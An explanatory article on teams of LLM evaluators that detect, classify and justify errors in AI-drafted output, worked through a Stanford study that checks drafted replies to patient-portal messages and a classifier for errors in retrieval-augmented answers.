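# Teams of LLM Evaluators That Classify and Explain Errors at Runtime

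## What an evaluator team does and when it runs

Mistakes in text generated by a large language model (LLM) can read as smoothly as the rest. An evaluator team is two or more LLM calls, with different roles or underlying models, that together evaluate one output. The team checks whether the output contains an error, picks the type of error from a fixed list and writes a reason for its choice. Some teams evaluate stored outputs to measure how good a system is. Others work at runtime, after a model has generated an output and before a person reads it or a computer acts on it.

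Hospitals, for example, already use LLMs to draft replies to messages that patients send through online portals. Clinicians in live pilots had to edit nearly all of these drafts before sending them, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*. A Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 primary care conversations found that the drafts often missed clinical context (Patient Care Online, *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies*, 2026).

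The usual safeguard is a clinician who reviews the draft, but clinicians can miss errors. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors, according to PC Med Project's summary, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Medical Economics reported that most of the physicians missed critical mistakes. The simulation was small, but its result is a reason to want an automatic check before the clinician's review. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built such a check at Stanford and tested it on archived messages in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*.

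### One reply, from draft to decision

Suppose a 58-year-old man writes to his clinic nine days after a knee replacement. His calf has been swollen since yesterday and hurts when he walks, and he asks whether he should continue his exercises. The model drafts a polite reply saying that some swelling is normal after this operation and that he should rest the leg, raise it and pause the exercises for two days.

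Most of this would seem like ordinary advice after knee surgery, but a swollen, painful calf soon after surgery can mean a blood clot in a leg vein, and a clot can travel to the lungs. The reply should have told him to get the leg examined the same day, and to call an ambulance if he became breathless or had chest pain.

The patient is invented, but this type of omission is familiar enough that Chen and colleagues have codes for it, "Missed Escalation of Care" and "Missed Safety Net Instructions" (in medicine, a safety net is advice on what to do if things get worse). *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, a narrative review, likewise lists urgency and warning symptoms among the points that need particular attention when LLMs draft patient communications.

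**Detection** comes first. One LLM call receives the patient's message, the draft reply and the relevant part of his record, and returns yes or no on whether the draft contains an error. Omissions are hard to detect because a check that compared each statement in the draft with the record might find nothing wrong. The evaluator has to work out what an adequate reply would contain and then check whether the draft leaves any of it out.

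**Classification** follows if the answer is yes. A second call receives the finding and the error taxonomy, a fixed list of error types that is often arranged in levels from broad to fine. Here both of the codes above apply. The label determines what happens next, because a missed escalation justifies interrupting somebody and a stiff tone probably does not.

The **justification** is the text that accompanies the label. A useful one might read, "The patient reports new calf swelling nine days after surgery, and the draft does not advise same-day assessment." A clinician can compare that sentence with the message in a few seconds. Determining whether it also describes how the model arrived at the label is a separate, harder problem.

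The last step is a **decision**, which an ordinary program can make by applying a rule to the label. The program releases the draft, flags it for the clinician, or blocks it until someone rewrites it. For the swollen calf, a clinic would presumably block the draft, or at least flag it prominently.

If the first call misses the omission, the second never runs, and the draft goes through unmarked. A team built this way can therefore classify only the errors its detector finds, however good the classifier is.

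### Offline evaluation and runtime guardrails

The same calls, with the same prompts, can serve two quite different purposes. In offline evaluation they judge stored outputs, with no effect on what any patient received. As a runtime guardrail they run before the output appears or the action executes, and their verdict can stop it. The distinction is standard among practitioners. hamel.dev's *Can my evaluators also be used to automatically fix or correct outputs*, an entry in a list of common questions about LLM evaluation, reserves the word "evaluator" for checks that typically run after the response and "guardrail" for checks in the critical path of the request. (An evaluator team, as defined above, can do either job.)

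A guardrail has a time limit. When a patient is waiting in a live chat, every extra call adds to the wait, whereas the team can take all night to count how many of last month's drafts left out a warning. Portal messages fall in between, because the check only has to finish before the clinician opens the draft, which might be ten seconds or an hour later.

A guardrail also acts on each case individually, so a wrong verdict on the draft for the man with the swollen calf can affect him directly. In an offline study, one wrong verdict does little harm because the totals only need to be about right.

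False alarms do more harm at runtime than offline, because a clinician may reread a sound draft or a patient may wait longer for an answer that was already fine. hamel.dev concludes that one would "almost never" put a slow or non-deterministic LLM judge in the critical path, because most guardrails have to be fast and must seldom block good outputs. It adds that the trade-off may differ by use, and names medical advice as a field where a missed error may do more harm than a false alarm. The advice is therefore a sensible default for a chatbot, but it applies less strongly to a clinic whose drafts wait in an inbox anyway.

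### The basic measures

How much false alarms matter depends on how many there are. Suppose the clinic runs its team on 1,000 drafts, and physicians then read all of them and decide which contain an error. The figures are invented.

| | Draft contains an error | Draft is error-free | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team flags it | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Team does not flag it | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

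The *base rate* is how common errors are in the drafts that the team checks, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%. *Sensitivity* is the share of real errors that the team flags. Here it flags 80 of 100, or 80%, and the other 20 are misses. *Specificity* is the share of error-free drafts that the team leaves unflagged. Here it leaves 810 of 900 unflagged, or 90%, and the other 90 are false alarms. *Positive predictive value* is the share of flags that mark real errors, here 80 of 170, or 47%.

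Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor measure of an evaluator team. The team in the table is right on 890 drafts (89%), but a team that never flagged anything would be right on 900 (90%).

Sensitivity and specificity look at the table column by column, and in principle they stay the same when errors become rarer (in practice they can shift too, if the errors that remain are harder to spot). Positive predictive value does not stay the same. Writing *b* for the base rate:

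PPV = (sensitivity × *b*) / (sensitivity × *b* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *b*))

If the clinic switches to a better drafting model and the base rate falls from 10% to 2%, the same checking team produces 16 true flags and 98 false ones per 1,000 drafts. The positive predictive value drops to 14%, so six flags out of seven waste somebody's time. Specificity would have to rise from 90% to about 99.6% to bring the positive predictive value up to 80% at the new base rate and the same sensitivity. A better drafting model therefore makes the checking team look worse, and a clinic that sees only the flags could easily conclude that the team has broken.

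The base rate of errors depends on both the model and what counts as an error. In a 2024 study, reported in Becker's Hospital Review's *Mass General Brigham*, six radiation oncologists reviewed answers to 100 made-up questions from cancer patients. They judged 82.1% of the answers by GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to be safe, and 58.3% fit to send without editing. The base rate is therefore about 18% if an error means "unsafe" and about 42% if it means "needs an edit". GPT-4 is an old model and neither figure describes current drafts, but the gap between the two definitions matters when comparing published results.

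The table also shows why a team can be good enough offline and still be a nuisance at runtime. Someone who knows the team's sensitivity and specificity can work back from the share of drafts flagged to the true base rate:

*b* = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With 17% of drafts flagged, the formula gives 0.07 / 0.70, or 10%, which is exactly right. It corrects the overall estimate for misses and false alarms, but it doesn't show the clinician which 90 of her 170 flagged drafts are fine.

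All four measures use a yes-or-no verdict. Studies that also compare the assigned error types use either exact-match concordance, which is the share of cases where the team and the human give identical sets of labels, or Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance.

### What "multi-agent" covers

Much of the literature calls such teams "multi-agent", a term that covers a wide range of designs. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) allows agents to come from the same LLM or from different ones, each with its own role. Chen and colleagues use the term for one of the simplest designs, two prompts in sequence, where the first detects an error and the second classifies it. A more complex design prompts a single model several times under different personas, each of which receives what the others have written. Different models can also fill the roles, either voting separately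 as a panel or debating by reading and answering one another before the verdict. The most complex designs use evaluators that look things up or run code before they decide.

*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) remarks that the field often uses "agent" loosely, and a later version proposes a test for what counts as an agent judge. It describes an ordinary LLM judge as a function, ŷ = J(*x*, *C*), which produces a verdict, ŷ, using only the output being judged, *x*, and whatever context is supplied with it, *C*. In an agent judge, at least one step must obtain new evidence, verify something specific, or reassess a judgement in light of another check's findings, and later steps must use the result. Role names, extra calls and voting are not enough by themselves.

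By that standard, three models that each answer "is this draft acceptable?" and then vote are an evaluator team but not an agent judge. They would qualify as an agent judge if one of them looked up the date of the patient's operation and passed it on to the others. A second evaluator is useful only if it can make different mistakes from the first, and the stricter definition is useful mainly as a warning that the label "multi-agent" is little evidence of this.

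### Where the idea came from

These teams combine two lines of work from 2023. One is the LLM judge, a single language model prompted to assess another system's output. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) compared such judges with the preferences of 58 experts and thousands of members of the public. It found that strong models agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as the experts agreed with each other. That result concerns strong models choosing between chatbot answers. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) points out that it does not establish whether smaller models, such as those a hospital might run on its own machines, judge as reliably.

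The other line of work is the safety classifier. For *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a small open model from Meta, on part of a set of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses. The model outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, lists the categories violated. The categories are part of the prompt, so a user can swap in a different list. Llama Guard was designed with real-time decisions in mind, and it detects and classifies violations in a single call but doesn't justify its verdicts.

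Multi-agent referees appeared in the same year. *ChatEval* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gave two copies of one model different personas and had them discuss, over two turns, which of two chatbot answers was better. On 80 open-ended questions, discussion raised agreement with the majority of three human annotators from 53.8% to 60.0% for ChatGPT and from 61.3% to 63.8% for GPT-4. When both copies of ChatGPT had the same role prompt, agreement fell back to 53.8%. More turns of discussion brought no clear improvement.

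ChatEval is weak evidence that a team beats a single judge, though people often cite it for that. On 80 questions, the team's gain over a single judge was two questions with GPT-4 and five with ChatGPT. The task was also to choose the better of two answers, which is different from noticing that a warning is missing. The finding about identical prompts is consistent with the point about shared mistakes, but it also rests on those five questions.

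Later systems gave the roles more structure and then added tools. In *When AIs Judge AIs*, Yu (2025) describes CourtEval, in which a critic and a defender argue before a grader revises its score, and later judges that inspect every step of another program's work. Yu reports that on 55 software development tasks, one of these later judges disagreed with the human majority 0.3% of the time, compared with 31% for a plain LLM judge.

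That gap has not carried over to judging in general. You et al. collected scores for five agentic judges and three non-agentic models on shared benchmarks. On RM-Bench, where the judge picks the better of two responses, a judge that can run code scored 83.7%, compared with 73.9% for the best non-agentic model. The other four agentic judges scored between 50.2% and 66.9%, below all three non-agentic models. The comparison is rough because the systems use different underlying models, and a judge choosing between two fixed answers has little need to look for evidence. You et al. also observe that each additional check adds cost and delay, which limits the use of such judges online.

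## A worked case: checking AI-drafted replies to patients

The Stanford checker searches old messages before running its two prompts. Chen and colleagues call the whole system Retrieval-Augmented Error Checking (RAEC). They posted a preprint in September 2025, and the peer-reviewed version in the proceedings of the Pacific Symposium on Biocomputing 2026 has the same results and a longer list of limitations. They also published enough raw counts for readers to work out several things that the headline figures don't show.

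### Building the error taxonomy

The researchers began with 246,588 message threads from Stanford Health Care's record system, dating from October 2024 to January 2025. They removed system notices, duplicates and incomplete threads, which left 146,681 exchanges across 11 specialties. Each exchange contains the patient's message, the LLM's draft and the reply the clinician sent.

Physicians and researchers who had studied AI-drafted replies listed the common faults and grouped them into 6 domains, 27 subdomains and 37 error codes. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, then labelled errors in 1,000 exchanges with these codes and proposed a new code whenever none fitted, which added 13. A physician reviewed the old and new codes together, sorted out duplicates, and added codes where the existing ones were too broad. After a further round of hand-coding on 100 messages, the taxonomy had 5 domains,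 24 subdomains and 59 codes. At least nine of the final codes must have come from the human revision, since the earlier steps produced only 50.

The five domains are clinical reasoning, communication quality and readability, accessibility, bias and stigmatization, and privacy and security. The codes under them range from "Incorrect Patient Name in Greeting" to "Omitted Differential Diagnosis", meaning the draft fails to consider other illnesses that could explain the symptoms.

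When o3-mini extended the list of codes, it could compare each draft with the clinician's final reply and see what the clinician had added. A runtime check happens before that reply is written, so some of the codes describe omissions that are much harder to spot at that stage. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that 1,000 exchanges were too few to supply good examples of the rarer codes.

### From message to label

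Suppose RAEC checks the draft for the man with the swollen calf. A search program first looks for similar messages in the archive. It represents each message as a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding, so that messages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The program keeps archived messages that match on physician, department and specialty, ranks them by how close their embeddings are to the new message's, and takes up to five, along with the clinicians' replies. If the man's doctor had told earlier patients with swollen calves to come in the same day, those replies would probably be among the five, and it would be easier to notice that the draft lacks this advice.

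The detection call receives these past exchanges, the patient's message, the draft and some information from the record, such as the last clinical note and earlier messages in the thread. If it finds an error, it writes a short summary and its reasoning. The classification call then returns one or more codes with confidence scores and a justification, in a fixed format that an ordinary program can read. The old replies are included as background, and the model is not prompted to imitate them or compare the draft with them directly.

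Other medical judges with retrieval may look up clinical guidelines, drug references or a hospital's written protocols, according to *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 134 studies. Past replies can contain details that no guideline covers, such as how soon a particular clinic can see someone. Clinicians seem to spend much of their editing on such details. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine ophthalmologists answered 144 questions about cataract surgery, and one of the main kinds of edit was adapting generic drafts to local practice and patients' expectations.

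The design also has a weakness. If a physician habitually leaves out warning signs, five of her old replies could make the omission look normal.

To test the search itself, a physician reviewed the results for 56 messages and judged about 86% of them helpful. The physician also re-ranked the five results for each message. Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between two rankings, averaged 0.77, so the physician and the program put nearly nine out of ten pairs of results in the same order.

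It is less clear whether the archive resembled that of a live system, which would contain only past messages. The researchers embedded messages from all 146,681 exchanges, including those from which they drew their test messages, and they do not describe removing the message under test or anything sent after it. They presumably excluded the test message, since otherwise it would have been the top result in its own search, with its answer attached. Later messages from the same patient would be easier to overlook.

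### The test on archived messages

The researchers ran RAEC on 1,570 messages that they had not used to build the taxonomy. They also ran a plain version that used the same two calls but no retrieved examples. The plain version flagged 350 drafts (22%) and RAEC flagged 307 (20%).

A single physician then labelled 100 of these drafts using the same taxonomy. The researchers chose the 100 to include equal numbers of flagged and unflagged drafts. Neither version flagged exactly half of them. The numbers would fit if a draft counted as flagged when either version flagged it, but the researchers do not specify this. The results below compare both versions with the physician's labels.

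| | Domains | Subdomains | Codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-match concordance, plain | 45% | 35% | 33% |
| Exact-match concordance, RAEC | 56% | 50% | 50% |
| Sensitivity, plain | 57.5% | 38.3% | 29.4% |
| Sensitivity, RAEC | 64.4% | 58.5% | 57.8% |
| Positive predictive value, plain | 46.7% | 29.5% | 22.7% |
| Positive predictive value, RAEC | 59.5% | 48.7% | 44.0% |
| F1, plain | 0.515 | 0.333 | 0.256 |
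| F1, RAEC | 0.618 | 0.531 | 0.500 |

Sensitivity and positive predictive value here count labels, whereas the earlier example of 1,000 drafts counted whole messages. If the physician gives a draft two codes and RAEC gives it one of those plus two others, the result is one hit, one miss and two false alarms. F1 combines the two measures into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

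For RAEC's codes this is 118 / (118 + 75 + 43), or 0.500.

Retrieval improved every figure in the table, most of all for codes, where the plain version did badly. The researchers tested the rise in concordance with McNemar's test, which uses only the messages where one version matched the physician and the other did not. The p-value for codes, 0.0002, is consistent with 18 messages that only RAEC got right and one that only the plain version did. For domains, the split seems to have been 17 to 6 (p = 0.037). With only 100 messages, the absolute figures are still imprecise, and a 50% concordance could easily be 40% or 60% in another sample.

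Both versions use the same two calls, so the difference between them measures only the effect of retrieving local examples. The study does not show whether two calls work better than one, so people should not cite it as a test of using a team of evaluators.

### What the counts imply for each message

A draft also counts as concordant if neither the physician nor the checker found an error in it, so RAEC's concordance of 50% does not mean that it classified half of the faulty drafts correctly. The physician found errors in 57 of the 100 drafts and none in the other 43. A program that never flagged anything would therefore have scored 43% on codes, ten points above the plain version and only seven below RAEC.

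Chen and colleagues do not report how many of the 57 faulty drafts each version flagged. But RAEC flagged 36 drafts in total, so it missed at least 21 of the faulty ones, and its sensitivity per message was at most 63%.

By the same reasoning, the plain version, with 43 flags, could have caught at most 75% of the faulty drafts. Its concordance lowers that ceiling. Let *x* be the number of faulty drafts it caught. Its other 43 − *x* flags were false alarms, so it left 43 − (43 − *x*) = *x* of the 43 error-free drafts unflagged. Each of those *x* drafts counts as concordant, and total concordance on codes was 33, so *x* is at most 33, or 58% of the faulty drafts.

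The domain labels set a lower limit on the number of faulty drafts RAEC caught. RAEC and the physician gave the same domain to the same draft 47 times. At most 18 of these matches were outside clinical reasoning, because the physician marked communication errors in only 16 drafts and bias in two, and the other two domains had no matches. At least 29 matches were in clinical reasoning, each on a different draft, so RAEC caught at least 29 faulty drafts. A similar subtraction gives a lower limit of 23 for the plain version.

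| | Plain version | RAEC |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts flagged, of 100 | 43 | 36 |
| Faulty drafts caught, of 57 | 23–33 | 29–36 |
| Sensitivity per message | 40–58% | 51–63% |
| False alarms, among 43 error-free drafts | 10–20 | 0–7 |
| Faulty drafts given exactly the physician's codes | 0–10 | 7–14 |

RAEC's clearest advantage is that it raised fewer false alarms, at most seven compared with at least ten. Not flagging error-free drafts accounts for at least three, and possibly all, of the 17 extra concordant messages.

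The bottom row is much less encouraging. RAEC matched the physician on 50 messages, but for 36 to 43 of those, both found no error. RAEC therefore assigned exactly the physician's codes to 7 to 14 of the 57 faulty drafts.

### Too many labels

Exact matches were few partly because RAEC assigned too many codes. It gave 134 codes to the 36 drafts it flagged, about 3.7 each. The physician gave 102 codes to 57 drafts, about 1.8 each.

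The domain labels have the same problem. Both versions gave a clinical reasoning label to every draft they flagged. RAEC also gave a communication label to 32 of its 36 flagged drafts, although the physician found communication errors in only 16 drafts. RAEC's domain labels would therefore be little help in deciding which flags justify interrupting a doctor.

The study also leaves a good part of the taxonomy untested. The counts behind the code-level results total 3,600 for RAEC and 3,700 for the plain version, or 36 and 37 codes for each of the 100 messages. The calculation therefore seems to leave out about 22 of the 59 codes, presumably because nobody assigned them.

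The LLMs' labels also differed from the physician's view of which errors mattered. Both versions often assigned "Ambiguous or Conflicting Instructions" to drafts that the physician considered straightforward. In the full set of 1,570 messages, this code made up 28% of the plain version's labels and 22.7% of RAEC's. A larger share of RAEC's labels were for missing empathy (8.6%, versus 6.7% for the plain version) and for drafts that were too short (7.9% versus 5.8%). Chen and colleagues suggest that the retrieved replies may have brought the clinicians' writing style into the comparison. That would be useful if the aim is drafts that sound like the clinic's doctors, but it has little to do with safety.

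Both versions were weakest on local workflow, where the physician marked many more violations of the clinic's procedures than either did. For example, a draft might tell a patient to phone the front desk about a refill when the clinic handles refills through a separate form. Chen and colleagues point out that many such rules are "tribal knowledge" that nobody has written down, even internally, so searching the hospital's protocols would solve only part of the problem. Better searching of old replies might not be enough either, because in some cases the retrieved replies revealed the rule and RAEC still missed the violation.

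*A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025) reports a similar limit in a separate test of medical error detection. Retrieved examples helped GPT-5 locate the faulty sentence in cases about management, treatment and medication, but both GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 still lagged behind clinicians on errors that depend heavily on reasoning. Examples seem to help most when the correct answer is a fact the model can look up in them.

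Retrieved examples also seem to help less with drafting than with checking. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, the Dartmouth researchers Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) gave three small models five retrieved examples each before asking them to draft replies. Their main score, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how closely a draft's content matches what a clinician would write. It rose from 0.10 to 0.13 on one dataset and from 0.16 to 0.18 on another. These scores are not comparable with RAEC's, but a smaller gain would make sense because a checker only has to notice that something is missing, while a drafter has to guess what a particular doctor would add.

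### What the check could add to a clinician's review

A checker that misses at least a third of faulty drafts may still be useful if the clinicians who read the drafts miss more. In the study by Biro and colleagues, the 20 physicians missed about two-thirds of the errors in the four faulty drafts, as Biro and Ratwani report in *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare*. At least 13 physicians missed each error, according to PC Med Project, and only one corrected all four. One draft misspelled a medication name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one understated the urgency of a possible blood clot, and one treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood that needs emergency treatment) as a stomach bug.

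Medical Economics reports that between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited, and only five of the 20 noticed the missed ketoacidosis. Yet 90% said they trusted the AI's performance. Biro and Ratwani suggest several explanations, including automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less carefully as it becomes more reliable. Fourteen of the 18 drafts were fine, so the physicians had some reason to check them less closely.

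Combining the two studies gives a rough estimate of RAEC's benefit. Suppose clinicians correct a third of faulty drafts unaided, and RAEC flags 51% to 63% of faulty drafts. If clinicians fixed every flagged draft and still caught a third of the rest, they would correct 67% to 75% of faulty drafts. If they stopped reading unflagged drafts carefully and caught no errors in them, they would still correct 51% to 63%.

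This calculation is probably too optimistic. The Stanford physician counted all kinds of errors, from missed emergencies to unclear wording, whereas two of Biro's four errors could have killed someone. Chen and colleagues looked at agreement for individual codes but did not publish the figures, so nobody outside the project can tell how often RAEC catches missed escalations. The calculation also assumes that clinicians act on every flag, which is doubtful if some flags are false and each comes with three or four codes.

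It also assumes that RAEC and the clinicians miss errors in different drafts. In the Stanford data, clinicians had used only 132 of the 1,570 drafts, about 8%, which fits the low uptake that *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found in live pilots. RAEC found 0.27 errors per draft in the ones they had used and 0.69 in the ones they had discarded. Clinicians were evidently rejecting some of the same drafts that RAEC flagged, especially those with obvious faults such as incomplete answers or another patient's data.

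This difference is a reasonable sanity check, since a checker that flagged drafts at random would not show it. It also suggests that a clinician would have thrown away many of RAEC's flagged drafts anyway.

Chen and colleagues report that missed escalations and missing safety-net advice were slightly more common in the drafts that clinicians used. We would expect this if clinicians notice a wrong name but overlook a missing warning, and Biro's results make that plausible. But the used drafts contained only 36 errors, and the largest of these increases, 1.1 percentage points, amounts to fewer than two drafts. RAEC also supplied all of the labels, so the comparison leaves out any omission it failed to detect.

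### How far "real-time" holds

Chen and colleagues describe RAEC as a "real-time" framework. Its design would suit that use because it doesn't require the clinician's final reply. But every result comes from archived messages, so no flag reached a clinician or changed a draft. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this in the peer-reviewed version and name live integration as a goal, with feedback going directly to the drafting model.

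The researchers describe the search as low-latency but report no response times for the full pipeline. This matters less for portal messages than it would for live chat. They also do not name the model that does the checking, which makes the results hard to reproduce. They mention that retrieval helps the model find flaws in "its own output", which may mean that the same model wrote the drafts. If so, that is a concern because a judge can share failure modes with the model it evaluates, as Li and colleagues warn.

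A live trial would show what clinicians do with the flags. Stanford already collects such data for other LLM tools. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes automated tasks whose logs record delays, timeouts and errors. Clinicians can mark whether they agree with an output, and for some tasks the hospital tracks how many flagged patients received the recommended follow-up. Stanford Health Care also tested the drafting tool prospectively in a five-week pilot in the summer of 2023.

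No comparable trial of RAEC appears to have followed. Some newer research on drafted replies also relies on old messages. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026) compared drafts from different systems on 51 messages and concluded that a human still has to review them before they are sent.

RAEC flagged 36% of the 100-message sample but only 20% of the full 1,570, so the sample has too small a share of unflagged drafts, which include all its misses. RAEC's sensitivity in ordinary traffic is therefore probably below the 51% to 63% worked out above, and a fair estimate would require reweighting the sample. For the same reason, the physician's 57% is not a base rate. Chen and colleagues stated in their preprint that LLMs make clinically consequential errors in a third to a half of their outputs, but the peer-reviewed version no longer gives a figure.

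Only one physician reviewed the drafts. Another might have found errors in 40 of them, or in 70, and every number in both tables would change. Clinicians' ratings varied in the radiation oncology comparison, and Seegmiller and colleagues collected three experts' replies to each of 40 messages to measure how far clinicians differ. Without a second reviewer at Stanford, a 50% concordance is hard to interpret. RAEC is close to the best possible result if two doctors would give identical codes to only 55% of the messages, but well short of it if they would agree on 85%. Chen and colleagues plan to recruit more physicians and measure their agreement.

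Finally, nobody scored the justifications. The researchers used the physician's labels to check the codes, and they do not report whether the justifications were accurate or whether a clinician would find them useful. If RAEC gave the swollen-calf draft the code for a missed escalation but justified it with a symptom the man never mentioned, it would still have counted as a success in the study. The researchers also do not analyse the confidence scores, although a clinic could use them to show only the most certain flags.

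## Defining the errors and dividing the work

RAEC rarely assigned a faulty draft exactly the codes the physician chose. Part of the reason may be the list of codes rather than the model that applied it. The reply about the swollen calf fits two codes and arguably a third, for an overlooked diagnosis, so two careful readers could code it differently without either being wrong. It therefore makes sense to settle the list of errors before dividing the work among LLM calls.

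### Building the list

Designers who work top-down categorize possible failures before reading any examples. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, identifies three common ways to do this: by the part of the system that failed, by the stage at which it failed, or by how one failure leads to another. A top-down list is quick to write and points to the component that needs fixing. But it may include categories for failures that rarely happen, and it has none for failures that nobody anticipated.

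In the inductive approach, people read examples of failures, describe what went wrong, and group the descriptions into codes. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) used this approach to build the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). Expert annotators studied 150 traces, which are records of everything a group of LLM agents wrote and did during a task. They compared their labels and revised the codes over several rounds, ending with 14 failure modes in three categories: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the result. Agreement between annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The published dataset contains more than 1,600 labelled traces from seven multi-agent frameworks.

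A kappa of 0.88 is high, but it comes at the end of a process designed to raise it. It shows that people who helped sharpen the definitions can apply them consistently. A newcomer or an LLM might apply them less consistently.

Agreement also doesn't show that the list is complete. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) presents a later taxonomy for agents that each keep their own private information, and compares it with MAST. Some of the new failures have no MAST counterpart, such as an agent never discovering that another one has the capability it needs. Three MAST modes, including "conversation reset" and "step repetition", don't arise in these systems because they presuppose a shared process. An inductive list fits the systems whose failures it was built from, so a clinic that builds its codes from primary care drafts should expect gaps when it starts checking oncology drafts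 or changes the drafting model.

An evaluator team is itself a multi-agent system, so MAST is also useful for classifying the team's own failures. The team's designers need to list these separately from errors in the drafts. Suppose one evaluator notices the missing advice about the calf and the next one disregards the finding. The draft's error is a missed escalation, and the team's failure is what MAST calls "ignored other agent's input". Recording only the draft's error would show that the team missed something, but not at which step the finding was disregarded.

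Most practical lists mix the two approaches, as RAEC's did. A short top-down list is a reasonable start if somebody then reads a few hundred real outputs and revises it.

### How fine the codes should be

An error code is worth having if it changes what happens next. For example, a wrong name in the greeting deserves its own code because a program could correct it without human help. If two codes always lead to the same action, the runtime check can treat them as one, even if the people improving the drafting model want to count them separately.

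Narrow codes also require many labeled drafts to test. If 10% of drafts contain an error and a code accounts for 1% of the errors, physicians have to label about 20,000 drafts to find 20 examples. If the evaluator team catches 16 of those 20, its true sensitivity for that code could plausibly range from about 60% to 90%. Arranging codes in levels helps because a clinic can act on the broad category while it collects examples of the narrow codes.

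Overlapping error types cause a different problem. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, list 16 error types for systems that search documents before answering, and note that an early error often causes later ones. If the search misses a passage, the model may invent an answer, and both error types then apply. Their annotators first picked the earliest stage that had gone wrong, then chose one or more error types within it.

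The alternative is to allow any number of labels. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) does this because several causes can interact in one failure. Multiple labels preserve more information, but they make exact agreement harder to reach, and an LLM may assign too many of them, as RAEC did. A precedence rule avoids these problems but can hide an important error. For example, a clinician needs to know that a dose is invented, even if a failed search caused it. With either option, the annotators and the LLM need the same written rule. Otherwise, some of the measured disagreement will be about the rule.

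### Severity and the "other" option

Severity belongs in a separate field because the same type of error can be trivial or dangerous. For example, leaving out safety-net advice matters little in a reply about a mild cold but a great deal in the reply about the calf.

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye et al., 2026) classifies each alleged error in a mathematical proof as "not real", "minor" or "substantial", and only a substantial error invalidates the proof. The checker found mistakes in each of 11 mathematical preprints from OpenAI, and human experts confirmed them, but the papers' main conclusions still held after revision. A check that rejected any paper with a real error would have rejected all 11. Nie and colleagues add that a flaw that is acceptable in a proof sketch can cause a serious accident in production, so the levels need to be redefined for each use.

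The list also needs an "other" option with room for a short description. Leung and colleagues' prompts don't have one. Their prompt for document-splitting errors starts from the premise that one occurred and requires the model to choose one of three types. If the fault was elsewhere, the model still has to name a splitting error, and that label looks the same as a correct one.

People run into the same difficulty when they use someone else's taxonomy. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) matches three failed forecasts to MAST. Two fit reasonably well. In the third, the agents had drifted towards a midpoint between their estimates, and no single MAST code described this properly. An "other" option groups such cases for a person to read, and several similar ones are a good reason to add a code. The model can also overuse "other" for cases that are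 hard to classify, so the share of these labels is worth monitoring.

### Dividing the work by pipeline stage

Once the list exists, the simplest way to divide the work is by the stages of the system under test. Leung and colleagues did this for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system splits documents into chunks, retrieves the chunks that seem relevant to a question, reranks them to keep the best, and generates an answer. Their classifier, RAGEC, identifies which of these four stages caused a wrong answer.

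First, an LLM compares the answer with the known correct one. If the answer is wrong, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, reads all the chunks of the source document ten times, each time picking the ones needed to answer the question. RAGEC keeps the chunks that the model picked more than eight times.

An ordinary program then works backwards through the pipeline. If more than half of the needed chunks reached the generator, it attributes the error to generation. If not, and the reranker discarded a needed chunk, it attributes the error to reranking. To help the program choose between chunking and retrieval, the LLM lists the main concepts in the question and looks for each in the needed chunks. If the LLM finds fewer than 80% of the concepts, the program attributes the error to chunking. Otherwise, it attributes the error to retrieval.

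The last call selects an error type from that stage's list, using only material relevant to the stage. The system runs this call ten times and keeps the most frequent answer.

Leung and colleagues labelled 377 wrong answers by hand and compared RAGEC with two other designs that used the same small model. The first put all 16 error types and all the evidence in a single prompt. The second checked each stage in turn, from chunking to generation, and stopped at the first error it found.

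| | Right stage | Right error type | Right type, if the stage is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 41.1% | 31.1% | 76% |
| Stages in order | 47.5% | 36.3% | 76% |
| RAGEC | 57.8% | 40.3% | 70% |

The last column follows from the other two because each type belongs to only one stage, so a label with the wrong stage can't have the right type. It suggests that RAGEC's whole advantage comes from finding the stage. Once the stage was right, the shorter list of types did not make the final choice any more accurate, although the extra cases where RAGEC found the right stage may have been harder.

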